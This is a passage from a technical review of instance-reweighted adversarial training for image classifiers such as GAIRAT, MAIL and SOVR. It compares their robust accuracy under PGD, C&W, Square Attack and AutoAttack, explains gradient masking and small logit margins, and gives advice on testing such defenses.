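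That comparison does include other methods that used the same architecture and, according to Zhang and colleagues, the same extra images. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its own parameters, scored 60.04% without reweighting any examples. MART, which puts more emphasis on examples the model gets wrong, scored 56.29%, more than three points below RST. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their approach can produce "a competitive model" when it has additional data. The result supports that conclusion, since RST can use ω to choose between PGD and C&W examples without a visible loss of robustness, but it gives no good evidence that doing so makes the model more robust.

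## Why does reweighting examples help against PGD but not against other attacks?

Later papers give three main explanations. Yang and colleagues blame gradient masking, Gao and colleagues blame weights that depend on a single attack, and Kanai and colleagues blame small logit margins. These can all be true at once, because masking describes how PGD fails, small margins describe the network it fails on, and the weights may have produced that network. The three groups disagree mainly about how to repair the method.

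### Results attack by attack

Yang and colleagues ran the attacks in AutoAttack separately on GAIRAT and on their own method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization). Both networks are WRN-34-10 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, cross-entropy loss | 67.27 | 58.38 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 63.14 | 56.07 |
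| APGD, DLR loss | 46.48 | 55.17 |
| FAB | 49.35 | 56.69 |
| Square Attack | 55.19 | 63.50 |

Most of the drop in GAIRAT's score comes from changing the attack's loss function. Moving from PGD to APGD keeps the cross-entropy loss but improves the search, and GAIRAT loses 4.1 points. Moving from cross-entropy to DLR lowers its score by another 16.7 points, while ARoW loses only 0.9. The DLR attack alone brings GAIRAT within a tenth of a point of its full AutoAttack score.

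The Square Attack result is another warning sign. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, and an attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so a good gradient attack should do at least as well. A gradient attack does better by more than seven points on ARoW, but on GAIRAT Square Attack beats APGD with cross-entropy by eight points, so following the gradients was worse than not using them.

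In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) found the same reversal with two black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs. Their GAIRAT network kept 57.09% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 51.97% under Square Attack and 52.15% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs at many nearby points. Their AT network was instead more accurate under the black-box attacks, with 60.12% under Square Attack and 61.05% under SPSA, compared with 54.45% under PGD. The researchers suggest that GAIRAT may encourage gradient obfuscation, another name for masking.

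Square Attack differs from PGD in two ways, however. It uses no gradients, and it measures progress by the gap between the true class and its strongest rival instead of by cross-entropy. Comparing it with gradient attacks that also target rival classes separates the effects of these two differences. In the table, APGD with DLR lowers GAIRAT's accuracy 8.7 points further than Square Attack does. In the tests by Fakorede and colleagues, the C&W attack lowered it to 44.96%, seven points below Square Attack. The gradients of GAIRAT's logits are therefore useful to an attacker, and PGD's weakness comes from how cross-entropy combines them. This fits the earlier argument that PGD pushes GAIRAT's images toward the wrong classes.

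Yang and colleagues describe the masking differently, as gradients close to zero, and conclude that PGD's altered images stay close to the originals. This conclusion seems doubtful, because a small gradient does not shorten PGD's steps unless it rounds to zero. Their evidence is the pattern of scores, which a badly aimed attack would also produce.

GAIRAT's advantage over AT against PGD on CIFAR-10 also doesn't hold on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. Fakorede and colleagues measured 25.74% for GAIRAT and 28.57% for AT under PGD on CIFAR-100, and GAIRAT trailed by almost seven points on TinyImageNet. The gap between GAIRAT's PGD and AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100 was still about twice as wide as AT's, so masking appears to raise its PGD score there too, but not enough to match AT's.

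### Why more PGD steps do not reveal the problem

Zhang and colleagues had checked their results with up to 100 PGD steps and seen little change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) show how extra steps can make little difference even when a modified attack would succeed. Their paper, *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, introduced MAIL and shares three authors with GAIRAT. They ran PGD for 50 steps on one image. The loss almost stopped rising at step 14, and the attack still had not succeeded by step 50. When they gave PGD momentum and a step size chosen by search, it succeeded at step 15.

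When PGD gets stuck on an image, it can distort training as well as testing. GAIRAT weights each image by how many steps PGD needs to make the model misclassify it, so an image on which PGD gets stuck looks "guarded" and gets almost no weight, even if a better attack would succeed.

Adding attacks that use the same loss does not help much either, because they can all fail for the same reason. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on attacks against machine-learning systems that read ballots, reports an extreme case in which masking affected PGD, APGD and a momentum-based attack on a ResNet-20 when they used cross-entropy. Even with ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other, the momentum attack left one model with 16% accuracy instead of zero.

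Researchers still use long attack runs as a check. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises the number of attack steps to 500 so that attackers have enough steps to overcome masking. It also attacks its defense with three different kinds of loss, and GAIRAT's results suggest that varying the loss is a much more informative check than adding steps.

### Weights that depend on one attack

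Gao and colleagues argue that an image can be safe from one attack but vulnerable to another, so weights based on PGD will be too low for images that other attacks can make the model misclassify. They found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. With the original settings, a weight that low means the model still classified the image correctly after at least five of the ten PGD steps.

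They then ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability to PGD and again by vulnerability to C&W. The 10,000 most vulnerable images differed between the two rankings, for both an AT network and a GAIRAT network. In their plots, images in the top 10,000 of only some rankings far outnumber those in the top 10,000 of all of them.

Part of this disagreement comes from how vulnerability is measured, though. The PGD measure uses the probability of the true class, where lower means more vulnerable, while the C&W measure uses the gap between that probability and the highest wrong one, where smaller means more vulnerable. Suppose the model gives one attacked image 40% for the true class and 35% for one wrong class, and gives another 30% for the true class and about 8% for each of the other nine. The PGD measure ranks the second image as more vulnerable and the C&W measure ranks the first as more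 vulnerable, even if both attacks produced identical pictures. The difference still matters for GAIRAT because only the first image is close to being misclassified.

GAIRAT stayed weak against C&W even when it trained on C&W examples, so a mismatch between training and test attacks cannot fully explain the weakness. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weight formula suits only PGD, which attributes the weakness to the weights rather than the choice of training attack.

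### Small logit margins

Kanai and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image with PGD and recorded the trained networks' logit margins. The histogram of margins for AT has two peaks, one for easy images with large margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. The histograms for GAIRAT and MAIL each have a single sharp peak near zero.

Reweighting was meant to move the hard images toward the easy ones, but it moved the easy images toward the hard ones. On PreActResNet-18, the average margin was 3.66 for AT, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL. On the larger WRN-34-10, it was 6.96 for AT and 0.72 for GAIRAT.

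An image with a small margin is easier to attack because the logits don't have to change as much. Suppose no change within ε can move any logit by more than 0.3. An attacker can then at most lower the true class's logit by 0.3 and raise another class's by 0.3, which reduces the margin by 0.6. An image with a margin of 3.66 is certain to stay correctly classified, but one with a margin of 0.26 might not.

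Robustness depends on how large the margin is relative to how fast the logits can change. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger without making the model more robust. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with the size of the logits' gradients and counted the images for which the margin was too small. Most of the reweighting methods had more such images than AT, and methods with many of them on the test set tended to have low accuracy under AutoAttack. The count is an estimate, because the gradient at one point can understate how fast a logit changes nearby, so an image whose margin appears large enough may still be vulnerable.

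They also offer a reason why weights fail to enlarge the small margins. In a simplified problem where training moves the logits of one image directly, they prove that the margin under cross-entropy eventually grows roughly as log(K·w·t), where K is the number of classes, w the image's weight and t the training time. Because of the logarithm, increasing the weight adds very little to the margin. In the earlier example of a batch with two attackable and eight guarded images, GAIRAT multiplies the weight of each attackable image by five, which would add about 1.6 to its margin. It divides the weight of each guarded image by about 4,000, which would subtract 8.3. Real images share one network, so these numbers are not predictions, but the histograms show the same imbalance, with the easy images losing far more than the hard ones gain.

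Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021) give a related explanation in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*. They observed that reweighting makes the network's internal features for different classes overlap, and that this overlap leads the model to spread its probability over many classes (high entropy) on more examples. An attack aimed at a particular wrong class can then easily change the predicted label.

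High entropy often accompanies a small margin, but not always. A model that gives the true class 40% and each of the other nine classes less than 7% has high entropy and a large margin. One that gives two classes 50% and 49% has much lower entropy and almost no margin. For this reason, Kanai and colleagues argue that the margin is the better guide. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) also complicate the entropy account, because they found in a study of TRADES that high-entropy models can be better at learning robustness.

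### Where the explanations agree and conflict

GAIRAT's small margins are consistent with masking. When logits lie close together, an image is easy to flip, but PGD is bad at flipping it because it pushes toward many wrong classes at once, as in the earlier logit-scaling example.

Wang and colleagues blame the small margins on weighting examples by step count. The count can take only a few values and depends on the path the attack happens to follow, and some images with the maximum count of ten are actually close to the boundary. MAIL replaces the count with a continuous measure based on the model's probabilities. Fakorede and colleagues still measured MAIL at 44.22% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, compared with 47.92% for AT, which suggests that the crudeness of the count is not the main problem.

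A more convincing explanation is that easy images get very little weight. Fakorede and colleagues tested a weight that doesn't use a PGD count and instead falls exponentially as the model's confidence in the unaltered image rises, from 7 at zero confidence to about 0.0003 at full confidence. Compared with AT on ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points but lowered it by 2.1 under C&W and 2.4 under AutoAttack, which is GAIRAT's pattern on a smaller scale. They think existing methods do badly on stronger attacks because those methods greatly reduce the influence of the less vulnerable examples.

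Results from different groups weakly suggest that steeper weights increase GAIRAT's deficit under AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues used fairly shallow weights (λ = 3), and on an 18-layer network GAIRAT fell 10 points below AT. Fakorede and colleagues used steeper weights than the original (λ = −1), and it fell 15 points below. On the larger WRN-34-10, however, the two deficits were about the same. A cleaner test would vary only the steepness of the weights and measure the margins and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

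### Do the repairs work?

Each explanation led to a fix. LRAT (locally reweighted adversarial training), by Gao and colleagues, trains on both a PGD and a C&W version of each image and weights them separately. Its weights also vary much less between images than GAIRAT's. Before normalization, an image whose true class has 90% probability after PGD gets about a third of the weight of an image whose true class has 10%. EWAT, by Kim and colleagues, keeps every example's basic weight and adds more for high-entropy examples.

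VIR, by Fakorede and colleagues, weights each image by the model's confidence on the original image and how much the attack changes the prediction, and adds a minimum weight. SOVR, by Kanai and colleagues, replaces the loss for hard images. ARoW weights the TRADES penalty for changing a prediction under attack, but not the loss on unaltered images.

The table compares each repair with the baseline that the same group trained on CIFAR-10, in percent under AutoAttack.

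| Repair | Network | Tested by | Repair's score | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRAT | ResNet-18 | Gao and colleagues | 48.60 | AT, 48.57 | +0.03 |
| LRAT | WRN-32-10 | Gao and colleagues | 46.13 | AT, 46.21 | −0.08 |
| EWAT | PreActResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues | 48.2 | AT, 48.0 | +0.2 |
| EWAT | WRN-34-10 | Kanai and colleagues | 51.6 | AT, 51.9 | −0.3 |
| VIR-AT | ResNet-18 | Fakorede and colleagues | 48.21 | AT, 47.92 | +0.29 |
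| VIR-AT | WRN-34-10 | Fakorede and colleagues | 51.94 | AT, 51.90 | +0.04 |
| SOVR | PreActResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues | 49.4 | AT, 48.0 | +1.4 |
| SOVR | WRN-34-10 | Kanai and colleagues | 53.1 | AT, 51.9 | +1.2 |
| ARoW | ResNet-18 | Yang and colleagues | 51.33 | TRADES, 49.63 | +1.70 |
| ARoW | WRN-34-10 | Yang and colleagues | 55.15 | TRADES, 54.31 | +0.84 |
| VIR-TRADES | ResNet-18 | Fakorede and colleagues | 51.03 | TRADES, 48.32 | +2.71 |
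| VIR-TRADES | WRN-34-10 | Fakorede and colleagues | 54.55 | TRADES, 53.09 | +1.46 |

LRAT, EWAT and VIR-AT all weight the cross-entropy loss, and all score within 0.3 points of AT under AutoAttack. They avoid GAIRAT's drop in robustness but don't measurably improve on AT. The methods that do improve on it change the loss or weight a separate penalty.

LRAT's breakdown gives little evidence that a wider choice of training attacks is what matters. It scored 47.72% under AutoAttack with reweighted PGD examples alone, and 47.80% with C&W examples added. Giving each image a minimum weight, with the unaltered image making up any shortfall, raised the score to 48.60%. Under the published settings, that minimum applies only when the true class keeps more than 99.7% probability after PGD. Such a rare correction seems unlikely to add 0.8 points, so the gain is weak evidence that protecting easy images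 helps, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

SOVR gives the margin explanation its best support. In each batch, it takes the images with the smallest margins, 40% of the batch on PreActResNet-18, and trains them with a one-vs-the-rest loss:

loss = −z₀ + Σₖ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

Here z₀ is again the true class's logit, and the sum is over all classes. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it raises the true logit and lowers every wrong one. In the simplified problem, the margin grows about twice as fast as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In training on CIFAR-10, applying this loss to every image gave margins 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy.

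SOVR had a higher average margin than AT on PreActResNet-18 (4.34 against 3.66), and its robustness rose, as the explanation predicts. But it scored lower than AT under PGD (50.9% against 52.5%). Someone who tested only with PGD would have preferred GAIRAT and rejected SOVR.

ARoW's gains over TRADES are less certain. ARoW also uses label smoothing, which softens the training labels. When Yang and colleagues gave TRADES the same softened labels on WRN-34-10, ARoW's lead fell from 0.84 points to 0.49. Both methods also average the network's parameters over training, and without that averaging ARoW scored 52.95% and TRADES 53.16%. ARoW was still about two points more accurate on unaltered images, so it balances accuracy and robustness better, but its example weights do not reliably make the network more robust.

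VIR-TRADES has the largest gains, but their cause is unclear. In the published settings, its penalty for changed predictions is at least 8 for every image, whereas the TRADES baseline uses 4 on ResNet-18 and 6 on WRN-34-10. Some of the improvement could therefore come from penalizing every image more, including the easy ones. A TRADES baseline with a penalty of 8 would show how much the unequal weights contribute.

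### How to test a reweighting defense

The most useful check is to run the same PGD attack with a different loss, which takes almost no extra compute. Replacing cross-entropy with the C&W loss reveals GAIRAT's weakness on every dataset where it leads under PGD. The new loss should be one that the defense did not use in training, and the AT baseline should be tested with it too. A drop of a point or two in accuracy is normal, but a drop much larger than AT's is a warning sign.

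A black-box attack is a way to check whether gradients are misleading, but it can fail to reveal that a defense is weak. MAIL's accuracy on WRN-34-10 was 58.86% under PGD and 58.34% under the black-box Square Attack, a difference too small to suggest a problem, yet AutoAttack lowered it to 47.10%. Black-box attacks are usually weak, so they are more reliable for exposing a bad gradient attack than for measuring robustness.

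Testers should also vary the scale of the logits and keep the lowest score for each model. The scaled attack misranked SOVR, so it works better for detecting masking than for ranking defenses.

Gao and colleagues recommend using diverse attacks during training as well, but caution that mixing in weak ones can reduce robustness. By diverse they mean attacks with different aims, such as lowering the true class's probability and raising a wrong class's. Different aims also matter in testing, where ten attacks that all maximize cross-entropy may reveal less than two that use different losses.

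AutoAttack covers most of these checks in one run, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls its use an "unwritten rule" for new defenses. However, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still describes GAIRAT and MAIL as making better use of a model's capacity by favoring images near the decision boundary. The weights were meant to do this, but the margins that Kanai and colleagues measured suggest that taking capacity from easy images did not make the hard ones more robust.
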